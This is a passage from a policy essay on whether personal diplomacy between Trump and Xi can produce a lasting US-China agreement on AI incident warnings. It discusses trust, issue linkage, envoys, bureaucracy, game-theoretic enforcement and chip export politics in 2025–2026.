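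Nicholas Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies* (2018) relies less on brain science. It argues that trust between two leaders can develop before their governments trust each other, and can then change how each interprets the other country's actions. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (2020), which Wheeler wrote with Holmes, argues that the bond depends much more on how the meeting goes than on the two personalities. It draws on the sociologist Randall Collins, who emphasised shared attention and mood among people who are together in one place and closed off from outsiders. By that standard, the unplanned lunch that kept Vladimir Putin waiting was probably the most useful part of the Shenzhen summit, rather than the hug at the airport.

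The evidence for all this is weaker than the theory. De Posch (2018), reviewing Holmes's later book, notes that scholars have neglected diplomacy partly because most of the sources are insiders' recollections, which are hard to generalise from. People who built their careers on summits also tend to remember the ones that worked. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled laboratory experiments in which more than 20,000 people judged whether someone was lying, and found that they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of them were judging strangers, so leaders who meet repeatedly may do better, but politicians have also had more practice at hiding what they think.

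Some famous misjudgements happened face to face. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. One of Wheeler's cases is more relevant to AI. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore in February 1999 to make peace with Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan while Pakistani soldiers were moving into Indian positions at Kargil. Historians still argue about how much Sharif's generals had told him, so he may have been sincere. If so, Vajpayee could have judged Sharif's intentions correctly and still not known about Kargil.

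Trump could likewise be right that Xi wants humans to control weapons, yet know little about what the People's Liberation Army is buying and even less about whether a company in Hangzhou can contain its AI agents. A personal meeting is most useful for an agreement that depends on a leader's own decisions, such as when to launch an attack, and least useful for accidents, because nobody intends them.

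Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2012 that leaders treat their personal impressions as good evidence of sincerity, whether or not those impressions are reliable. Yarhi-Milo later compared leaders with intelligence agencies. Mastro (2025) summarises the result in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. Leaders give most weight to vivid, direct experience, while agencies look at what they are trained to assess, usually military and other material strength. A president and his agencies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same rival. Trump's trust in Xi could make him more likely to sign an AI agreement, but it wouldn't improve the agreement, which he might then hand to officials who don't trust Xi.

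Warmth is also easy to fake. A gesture reveals something about a leader's intentions only if making it insincerely would do him more harm than making it sincerely, which isn't true of a hug. Trump nevertheless called Xi's airport welcome "a big win" before their talks began, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. Xi would reveal more about his intentions by publishing the understanding on military AI that Bessent described, because his own generals and foreign governments could then hold him to it.

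Officials can get much of the benefit of meeting in person without their presidents. Wong (2016) argues that diplomats who meet can exchange signs of their intentions, and by extension their governments', that other channels lose or distort. Bessent and He Lifeng had held eight rounds of talks by September, so they have probably had far more practice reading each other than Trump and Xi have. Meetings between the leaders add the most when it is unclear what a leader personally wants. This is often the case with Trump, whose officials can't always say what he will support next week.

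### Trading across ministries

Leaders have a clearer advantage when a deal covers several subjects. Suppose regular Chinese warnings about AI incidents would mean a gain of 3 points for the United States and a loss of 1 point for China, through embarrassment. A licence to buy better American chips would mean a gain of 4 points for China and a loss of 2 for the United States. Neither government would agree to its half alone, but the full deal would leave the United States 1 point better off and China 3 points better off.

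Officials would struggle to make this trade. The American officials who license chips have little use for Chinese incident reports, and China's security services would not be buying the chips. Each group would be giving something up for someone else's benefit. Trump and Xi outrank them all and can accept both halves at once, as they did in Busan with export controls and rare earths, and they can do it quickly.

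Issue linkage has drawbacks, though. First, it can lead a government to demand concessions for something it would have done without them. Beijing already has reason to exchange warnings, since it would like to hear about American accidents too. Once it learns that Washington will trade chips for warnings, it has a reason to withhold the warnings until Washington offers chips.

The larger drawback is that a dispute over anything else in the package can derail an AI understanding, even if the two governments never put the link in writing. In Shenzhen, Xi warned of setbacks in the relationship if Washington did not "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, The Standard reported, citing the Chinese readout. That warning is broad enough to cover AI. Taiwan tensions disrupted military and climate talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited the island.

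Trade could do the same damage. By late November China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its rare-earth shipments were also far below their level before the 2025 trade war. An American president could already use these shortfalls as an excuse to abandon a linked AI agreement. Xi could use a new American restriction on advanced AI chips, which took effect the day he met Trump. The administration was also considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

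One way to avoid this would be to link the issues only until an agreement is signed. Washington could issue a single batch of chip licences when the two leaders signed, and the warning arrangement would continue whatever happened to tariffs. But Beijing would then already have its chips, so it would keep sending warnings only if it found the arrangement worthwhile in itself. A cautious negotiator would therefore use chips to overcome an obstacle in the talks, such as a reluctant ministry, but would not rely on them to keep the warnings coming.

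### Leaving out the officials

Lindsey, in *Delegated Diplomacy*, argues that an envoy can be more useful than a direct line between leaders, provided he sympathises with the foreign government slightly more than his own government does. Spokojny (2023), in *H-Diplo Review Essay 516*, contrasts the book's conclusion with the reaction of Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, who exclaimed on receiving his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s that it was the end of diplomacy.

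Lindsey argues that a foreign government will keep quiet if it expects an envoy to use what it says against it, but can tell him more if it thinks he has its interests partly at heart and trusts him to be discreet. It also takes such an envoy's reassurances more seriously, which makes it easier for the two countries to cooperate. An envoy who only repeats his president's lines has no such effect. Lindsey contrasts two American ambassadors in the First World War. British officials confided in Walter Hines Page in London because they knew he liked Britain. James Gerard in Berlin mostly repeated Washington's talking points, and Lindsey thinks a more trusted ambassador might have cleared up some of the misunderstandings between the American and German governments.

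A Chinese official reporting an embarrassing AI accident would want the listener to keep quiet about it. Trump tells reporters about his talks with Xi within hours, so he is a poor person to confide in. A mid-level American engineer whom the Chinese had known for years would be a better choice, even if he had no power to promise anything.

Too much independence is dangerous, however. During the Cuban missile crisis, the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, was so close to John F. Kennedy that he regularly withheld vital information from his own government. Spokojny points out that Lindsey's statistics show that leaders choose sympathetic envoys but cannot be used to test whether such envoys get better results. Dennis Jett, reviewing Lindsey's book in The Foreign Service Journal (2023), thought it had almost no useful information about how diplomats work.

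Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, offers better evidence that diplomats matter. Their effect is normally hard to measure because a government may recall its ambassador when relations are already bad. Malis gets round this by using the State Department's practice of moving ambassadors on after three years, whether relations are good or bad. In data from 1960 to 2014, a change of ambassador lowered American exports to the host country and raised the risk of a militarised dispute with it. His explanation is that ambassadors want good relations with their host country more than anyone in Washington does, and that their influence drops for a while whenever one leaves. Malis did not compare ambassadors with presidents, but his results make it less likely that a friendly president can do without diplomats between summits.

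Officials can also slow negotiations down. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a principal who does not know how much an agreement would hurt his side and may send an agent who knows but is biased. The agent can help the principal get a better result, but in some versions of the bargaining the two sides waste time gradually finding out whether the agreement would hurt the agent's side a little or a lot. For example, an American intelligence official may know exactly how much an incident report would give away, and may also dislike telling Beijing anything. Trump cannot easily tell whether the official's warnings come from knowledge or dislike, so his preference for dealing with Xi himself is understandable.

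In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost explains what leaders lose when they do this. He divides national security systems mainly by whether officials can reach the leader and whether they share information with each other. In an integrated system, officials do both and can catch each other's mistakes. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader separately, so nobody checks its claims. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts officials out. Jost compared 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and found that leaders with integrated systems more often achieved their goals in international crises. Mastro adds that the kind of system predicted the outcome better than whether the country was a democracy.

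In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost said that once a leader stops listening, officials stop investigating and start working out what he already believes. They then look for evidence to confirm it, or write something so bland that nobody can blame them later. The leader ends up in an echo chamber even if no one has lied to him.

China has handled crises both with and without a working bureaucracy. In 1962 Mao Zedong feared that Taiwan was about to invade with American help. His diplomats suspected that Taiwan was acting alone, and asked the Americans through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. Kennedy personally approved a reassuring answer. The Chinese report of it went to Mao, the rest of the senior leadership, the Foreign Ministry, the intelligence service and the military commission, and Mao held back. The two leaders could have exchanged the same message by telephone,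 but then the diplomats and generals who had to act on it would not all have had it in writing. By 1969 Mao had wrecked his bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. That March, Chinese forces ambushed Soviet troops on the border because Mao expected Moscow to back down, but Moscow escalated.

Leaders have a reason to put up with bad information, because well-informed officials can embarrass them. Lyndon Johnson believed that his National Security Council leaked heavily, so he moved the big decisions on Vietnam to a small Tuesday lunch. Nothing leaked from the lunches, but they excluded most of the people who doubted that escalation would work.

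Mastro thinks Trump is following Jost's logic by creating fragmented institutions. Jost, speaking early in Trump's second term, saw warning signs but said it was too soon to tell. He thought Xi had inherited a siloed system, in which the military reports to Xi and other agencies don't check what it tells him. If that is still so, the Chinese diplomats who discuss military AI may know little about what the military is building, and Xi may hear only the military's account.

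Jost studies crises, in which a leader may have only days to choose. AI talks move more slowly, and a president can consult engineers before and after a summit. Mastro also objects that officials may lack good information themselves, a serious point about AI because the companies know so much more than the government. But an AI agreement can fail on details that no president would think to ask about, so the negotiation needs someone who knows enough to raise them. One such detail is whether an agent that breaks out of a test but is caught within an hour counts as an incident.

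### Keeping a promise after its makers leave

A promise between two presidents is usually informal. Lipson argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that governments choose informal agreements because they are quick and quiet, avoid ratification, and are easy to change or abandon. Such agreements can cover very serious matters, such as the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. But a country stakes its reputation on keeping a treaty, while informal promises are harder to see and easier to reinterpret. Guzman finds it odd that governments so often choose non-binding promises or leave out monitoring, since international law gives them few ways to enforce even the firmest commitments.

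A vague agreement can be worse than none. In 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles that wrongly appeared to show that the United States accepted Moscow's view of peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called parts of it a "pseudoagreement". The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could become another if Washington thinks it covers every strike and Beijing thinks it repeats an old slogan.

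Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides international cooperation into two stages. Governments first choose among several agreements that they would all prefer to none, although each likes a different one best, and then have to enforce the one they chose. Fearon treats enforcement as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the players expect the game to last a long time, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating. Scholars call this expectation the shadow of the future.

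An invented game shows what happens when the leaders behind a deal are about to leave office. In each round, a government gets 3 points if both keep the agreement and 1 if there is no agreement. If it cheats while the other complies, it gets 5 in that round, but the other government then leaves the agreement permanently and both get 1 in every later round. Compared with having no agreement, keeping the agreement gains a government 2 points in every round, while cheating gains it 4 once.

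Future rounds are worth less than the current one, for two reasons. Governments prefer gains now to gains later, so each round counts for only 0.9 times as much as the one before (the discount factor). The agreement may also collapse for reasons other than cheating, such as a new president dropping it. If it has an even chance of surviving each round, the next round counts for 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, times as much as the current one. The gains from keeping the agreement are then 2 now, 0.9 next round, about 0.4 the round after, and so on, for a total of about 3.6. Cheating gains 4, so a government that thinks ahead will cheat immediately.

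In general, the gain from keeping the agreement is 2 / (1 − x), where x is the discount factor multiplied by the agreement's chance of surviving each round. The gain reaches 4 when x is 0.5, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of survival must be at least 56%. The table shows the effect of changing one or two numbers at a time.

| Agreement | Chance of surviving each round | Gain from keeping it | Gain from cheating | Does it hold? |
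|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on departing leaders | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4 | No |
| Officials and laws support it | 0.8 | 7.1 | 4 | Yes |
| The first change of leader is risky, later ones less so | 0.5, then 0.9 | 6.7 | 4 | Yes |
| Cheating is less tempting and pays 4 instead of 5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3 | Yes |
| A trade deal worth 1 a round would collapse with it | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | Yes |
| The same link, but trade disputes make collapse likelier | 0.4 | 4.7 | 5 | No |

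The third row shows how much the pessimistic result depends on assuming that the danger from a change of president never falls. An agreement that survived one new president would probably be more likely to survive the next. The fourth row is somewhat encouraging for the incident channel, because a government that hides an accident only avoids some embarrassment. Secretly breaking a limit on AI training could put a country far ahead, so an agreement on training limits needs better odds of survival.

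The last two rows show both effects of linking the AI agreement to a trade deal. Governments have more reason to comply when cheating on AI would also destroy a valuable trade deal, assuming that nobody gains by cheating on the trade deal itself. But if the link lets a quarrel about soybeans end the AI agreement, this extra protection can disappear.

The game also assumes that each government notices cheating at once. That is optimistic for a warning system, where a lack of warnings might just mean that nothing has happened. If a government caught only half of the cheating in any round, and cheating could continue until caught, the agreement would need x to be at least 0.67, which would require a 74% chance of surviving each round. Better detection and greater political stability can therefore partly substitute for each other.

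Several things would make an arrangement between Trump and Xi more likely to survive a change of American president. A text in both languages would prevent a later dispute over what the two leaders meant. If American law required companies to report incidents, the reports would continue under any president. Named officials with a budget would have a reason to defend the arrangement, and support in both American parties would make a new president less tempted to drop it. Even an informal commitment can outlast the administration that made it. Ronald Reagan criticised Jimmy Carter's unratified SALT II arms treaty for years, but his administration promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

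Lengthening the shadow of the future also has a drawback. Fearon's main finding is that it makes governments bargain harder, because better terms are worth more when the agreement will last, and they may hold out for years. This would explain some of the speed of the Trump-Xi deals, because governments that aren't sure an agreement will outlast Trump have less reason to fight over the wording. A proper definition of an AI incident, meant to bind both countries for decades, would probably take much longer to settle.

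Shifts in power are another danger. The political scientist Tingley points out that a player who expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength against the other player later. The more the other player cares about the future, the more reason it has to act now, even if the result is worse for both. If Washington expects China to catch up in chips, or Beijing expects American AI systems to pull far ahead, the worried government may see little point in an agreement that holds only until the balance changes. A president's assurances would not help much, because he will have left office by then.

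### Do Trump's and Xi's styles make a deal likelier?

Most analysts who have discussed the two leaders' relationship were thinking about trade or chips, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, makes the best case for the personal approach. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said in a Bloomberg report on the Shenzhen summit carried by The Straits Times. She thinks officials in Beijing realise that divisions within Trump's administration lie behind the latest chip curbs, so they have a reason to stay close to the president, who can overrule the hardliners. The same reasoning would apply to AI if the Pentagon or the Commerce Department tried to block an agreement that Trump wanted. However, Trump let the chip rule take effect while he was in Shenzhen, which weakens her argument.

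George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, puts more weight on trust. He told The Straits Times that the two governments might start with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips, because early results could build "more mutual trust". Such trust would help with an AI agreement if the doubt were whether the other government keeps its word at all. But China has a patchy record on farm purchases, so starting there could just as easily reduce Washington's trust. Soybean purchases are also easy to verify, so success with them would reveal little about whether Beijing would report a runaway AI agent.

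Kyle Chan of Brookings, speaking specifically about AI, thinks that talks need approval from the top but that a grand bargain is very unlikely. These views are compatible because a leader's authority can start a negotiation without solving the later problems of detail and enforcement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua values regular summits if they leave institutions behind, which in effect is a request to give what leaders start a better chance of lasting.

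Sceptics disagree about what is wrong with leaders negotiating in person. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Trump and Xi in 2026, but he expected no substantive change from summit diplomacy because Washington had already chosen to compete with China. If he is right, the conflict comes from what the two countries want, and there may be little misunderstanding to clear up, so it hardly matters how well Trump reads Xi. His argument is more convincing for chips than for accidents, which neither country wants.

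Kuo Yu-jen, of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, thinks Beijing aims to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues that three summits gave China more room on Taiwan and technology while the United States made no strategic gains. Their complaint resembles Fearon's warning about bargaining. With another summit always a few months away, Xi has little reason to settle anything difficult at this one, and the pleasant atmosphere makes it easier to delay. On AI, Wang's verdict is too harsh, since a working incident channel would benefit Washington too, but the channel does not work yet.

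Trump said that he and Xi would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. He may well be right about their relationship, but an AI agreement founded on it would depend almost entirely on both men staying in office. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw shifting politics in Washington as a threat to the détente. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more confrontational period once the new Congress meets in January, with Democrats pressing the administration for strict export controls on the most advanced AI chips. He thinks Trump and Xi are strengthening their personal ties now because they expect this too.

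## What limits the concessions that Trump and Xi can make?

The best evidence of how far a president can go against his own government to please Beijing comes from exports of chips and other technology. Trump has made concessions on these exports since his first term, and officials or members of Congress have fought nearly all of them. He usually won until the end of 2025 but has won less often since. Xi also faces limits, which are harder for outsiders to see.

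### ZTE: a favour for Xi

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

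Xi asked Trump to look into the case. On 13 May Trump wrote that too many people in China had lost their jobs and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. The next day he linked the decision to the trade talks and to "my personal relationship with President Xi". In June, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross agreed to replace the ban with a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow, a new board and ten years of American compliance monitors inside the company.

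Senators from both parties, including Marco Rubio, tried to restore the ban through the annual defence bill, which the Senate passed by 85 votes to 10. The White House lobbied against their provision, and negotiators from the two chambers removed it. Congress settled for barring federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment. The Commerce Department let ZTE resume buying American parts on 13 July.

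Xi and Trump got what they wanted despite the Senate's objections and the Commerce Department's original decision. But the favour did little for the wider relationship. A week before the ban ended, Trump's first large tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, and Beijing retaliated the same day. The law on federal purchases is still in force. Rubio is now Secretary of State, and his department helped draft the chip rules of November 2026.

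### The H20 and H200: permission to sell

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to fall outside the Biden administration's export controls, but the Trump administration restricted its sale in April 2025, then allowed it in July. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) set out the argument that followed. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that if China could not buy American chips it would develop its own and might jump ahead. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, replied that Chinese companies still could not make chips like the H20 in large numbers and that selling them would help China win. Todd Young, a Republican senator, thought both arguments made sense. He wanted to replace decisions "chip by chip" with fixed criteria, though these would also have left Trump with less to offer in negotiations.

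Trump had reasons beyond those Hassett gave. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him hard, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 was part of the deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August the White House announced that Nvidia would pay 15% of its H20 sales in China in return for licences, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*.

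Chinese regulators then blocked some of the chip sales that American hawks wanted to stop. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China, Liberal.gr reported, citing the Financial Times. Huang said he was disappointed and that a company can serve a market only if the country wants it to.

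After the Busan meeting that autumn, Trump said China could not have Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation. But Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI* reports that Bessent suggested Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China once they were two to four steps behind its best product, perhaps in 12 or 24 months. On 8 December Trump went beyond the H20 by allowing exports of the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, with the government taking a 25% cut.

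Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had tried to stop this kind of sale with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with White House support, and congressional leaders left it out of the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting him.

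The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The approvals covered AMD chips as well as H200s. RadarOnline's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on Nvidia After Subpoena Threat* (2026) reports that they came from only 21 licence applications. But the approvals did not necessarily lead to deliveries. Bessent complained of a lack of Chinese orders, and by its November earnings call Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China altogether.

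Huang and Trump beat critics from both parties in Washington, but they had less success in China, where the government did not want its companies to depend on the chips Trump was offering. A president who hopes to trade chips for something else should worry about China's reluctance at least as much as about Congress.

### The rules of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department closed much of this loophole three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same rule applies to data centres serving companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries.

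The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's calculation speed with the precision of its numbers. That equals the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a low limit, because developers train frontier models on many thousands of such chips. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre in Malaysia that starts renting out more than the limit to a Chinese company must get a licence, and existing providers must get theirs within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

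The Commerce Department's announcement of its rule said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely disclose that another department wrote their rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took the statement as a sign of how divided the administration was.

The quarrel was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power and had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected it of passing some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. From autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials urged Lutnick to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from American technology. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick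 Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* cites people interviewed by Axios, who said Lutnick resisted because he feared worsening trade tensions with China. They also said Bessent confronted him in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. The Commerce Department said no such conversation took place.

Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department on 13 November, telling CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the Trade Representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026) reported that Trump said on 16 November that Lutnick may have held back to avoid angering China. Commerce listed the company a week later.

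One would expect Bessent and Commerce to take the opposite sides. Bessent runs the talks with He Lifeng and has the most to lose if they break down, while Commerce is supposed to enforce the controls. If the accounts of Lutnick's motives are right, Commerce gave China a concession by not acting, although neither president had negotiated it, and got nothing in return. Bessent may have wanted to save that concession for his own talks, or he may just have thought that Megaspeed was dangerous.

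The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave Bessent's side an opening. The New York Times had reported on 29 October that US officials believed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who had a relationship with Jensen Huang but is not related to him, was passing information to Beijing. China denies this, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* reported no publicly established evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation or that anyone stole Nvidia's secrets. But Lutnick had lost the help of the man who had argued most effectively for selling chips to China, and few politicians wanted to defend those sales.

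Huang was gone for only 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors*, Trump urged Nvidia to take Huang back, the Trump administration assured the board that his return posed no risk to national security, and the company announced it on 23 November. The new chip rules were already in force by then.

Bessent and the National Security Council prevailed over Lutnick, but it is less clear that they prevailed over Trump, who could easily have stopped or delayed the rules and was about to fly to Shenzhen. He had just lost the midterm elections and his favourite chip executive was in disgrace, so protecting Chinese companies' access to rented chips would have hurt him politically. He did keep some room for sales. The Straits Times reported that in Shenzhen he seemed keen to distinguish the most sophisticated chips from the less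 advanced ones that American companies could go on selling. Chinese ministries protested, but Xi went ahead with the summit.

### Congress and the courts

Congress's attempts to limit Trump's concessions through the defence bill failed in 2018 and 2025, but in 2026 they look likely to succeed. The Senate's version includes three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips.

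According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften these provisions. This time the lobbying failed. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders involved to approve all three bills for the final package, Eastland reported. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

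How much AI OVERWATCH would limit Trump's freedom to bargain depends on its details. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the version introduced in the House would require Commerce to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and that Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. But Trump could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Even with the new Democratic majorities, that would take dozens of Republican votes in the House and about a dozen in the Senate for each licence.

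An outright ban would be much harder for Trump to get around. The December version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 to case-by-case decisions, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If it became law this month, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, when Trump would have about seven months left in office. He could veto the whole defence bill, but when he vetoed one in December 2020, for other reasons, Congress overrode him within ten days. The White House has not endorsed the three bills, though it helped write parts of AI OVERWATCH on overseas data centres.

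How much Trump would lose if Congress banned Blackwell sales to China is debatable. He has already said the chips are not for China, so Congress would be forbidding something he claims he does not want to do. But a ban would also rule out the sales that Bessent suggested might come "down the road", the most valuable chip concession Trump had left to offer.

A former congressman argues against the bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), saying that Congress made the same mistake in 1998, when he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite comparison is a fair warning about lost sales but a weaker case against these bills, because Beijing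 was already steering its companies away from Nvidia's chips when Washington was offering to sell them.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, which will keep up the pressure. Global Times' *Democrats win control of US Congress* (2026) reported projections of at least 245 House seats and 54 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will run the committees that can call witnesses and demand documents. Republicans are already applying pressure of their own. After Lutnick withdrew from a hearing, Scott threatened to subpoena him, and Lutnick will now testify in public on 17 December, two days after the Miami summit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026). Attack of the Fanboy's *GOP senators call for Howard Lutnick’s resignation*, citing The Hill, reported that several Republican senators want him to resign. Officials who sign chip licences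 in the coming months will expect to have to explain them under oath.

Chinese analysts see risks as well as benefits in a weaker Trump. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times in *US midterms* (2026) that the new Congress could make it harder for the administration to offer concessions or carry out agreements, and that Beijing wants a counterpart who can deliver. Others expected China to press its advantage. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies warned that Beijing might conclude that Trump needs a deal more than Xi does and ask for too much, according to a Reuters report carried by Head Topics, *China sees short-term trade gain but long-term risk after Trump midterm losses*. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, would be satisfied with two more years of stability to prepare for a less friendly president. That goal gives Beijing a reason to keep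 talking but not to settle difficult issues.

The courts have mainly limited Trump's ability to threaten tariffs. In October 2025 he answered China's rare-earth controls by threatening an extra 100% tariff from 1 November. Since the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, his officials have turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires them to investigate a country's practices and hear from the public first. They are considering such tariffs against 16 economies, including China, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Trump can still raise tariffs on Chinese goods, but not overnight, so his threats put less pressure on Beijing. He also has less to concede, because he cannot offer relief from tariffs that the Court has already struck down.

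A court could also weaken the November chip rules. WilmerHale points out that Commerce used to advise companies that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Commerce had also backed a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A data-centre company could cite both facts in a lawsuit. If the company won, Beijing would gain a concession that Trump had never offered, at least until Congress passed the bill.

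### What binds a safety agreement and what binds only chip sales

Most of these disputes are about what American companies may sell, and they would have little effect on an agreement to share warnings about AI accidents.

| Constraint | Effect on chip sales | Effect on a safety understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The three bills in the defence package | Would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and tighten other controls | None directly, but Trump could no longer offer those chips in return for safety commitments |
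| The November chip rules | Restrict computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | None directly, but Beijing could cite them as a reason to stall |
| Democratic control of Congress | More hearings and pressure for stricter controls | Mixed: more suspicion of deals with Xi, but more support for rules on AI companies |
| The Supreme Court's tariff ruling | None | None, except that Trump has less to threaten or trade |
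| The Nvidia inquiries | Make officials afraid to approve licences | Make officials and executives warier of private contact with Chinese counterparts |
| Trump's opposition to regulation | Helps sellers | Makes duties on American developers less likely |

Nothing in the defence package would stop Trump from agreeing with Xi on which AI incidents to report. He could sign a written agreement without a Senate vote, provided he did not call it a treaty. Collecting the information from American companies is harder, partly because Trump revoked Joe Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. That order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on their largest training runs.

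Companies and the public now press Trump in opposite directions. He has responded to the safety worries of 2026 with voluntary measures. Huang visited the White House on 29 September to discuss AI safety, and Nvidia and five other technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord there on internal controls and outside auditors. Some members of Congress want more. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal safety standards for powerful AI models while generally leaving states free to be at least as strict, according to Kasanmascheff. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. Democratic senators are also arguing about whether to set up a new committee to help write AI laws.

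The new Congress could narrow what Trump can offer Xi on chips and still make a safety agreement easier to carry out. If a law required companies to report accidents, American officials would have information to share with Beijing. But members who have just spent weeks asking how China got American chips may not want an arrangement that also gives China details of American failures, and they could forbid agencies to spend money on one.

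Washington's belief that its lead in AI is a safety measure is another obstacle. In November, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If he means it, he will resist any safety proposal that would slow the leading country down. He has no such reason to resist a warning line, which a country can use whether it is ahead or behind.

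### What Xi can order and what he can't

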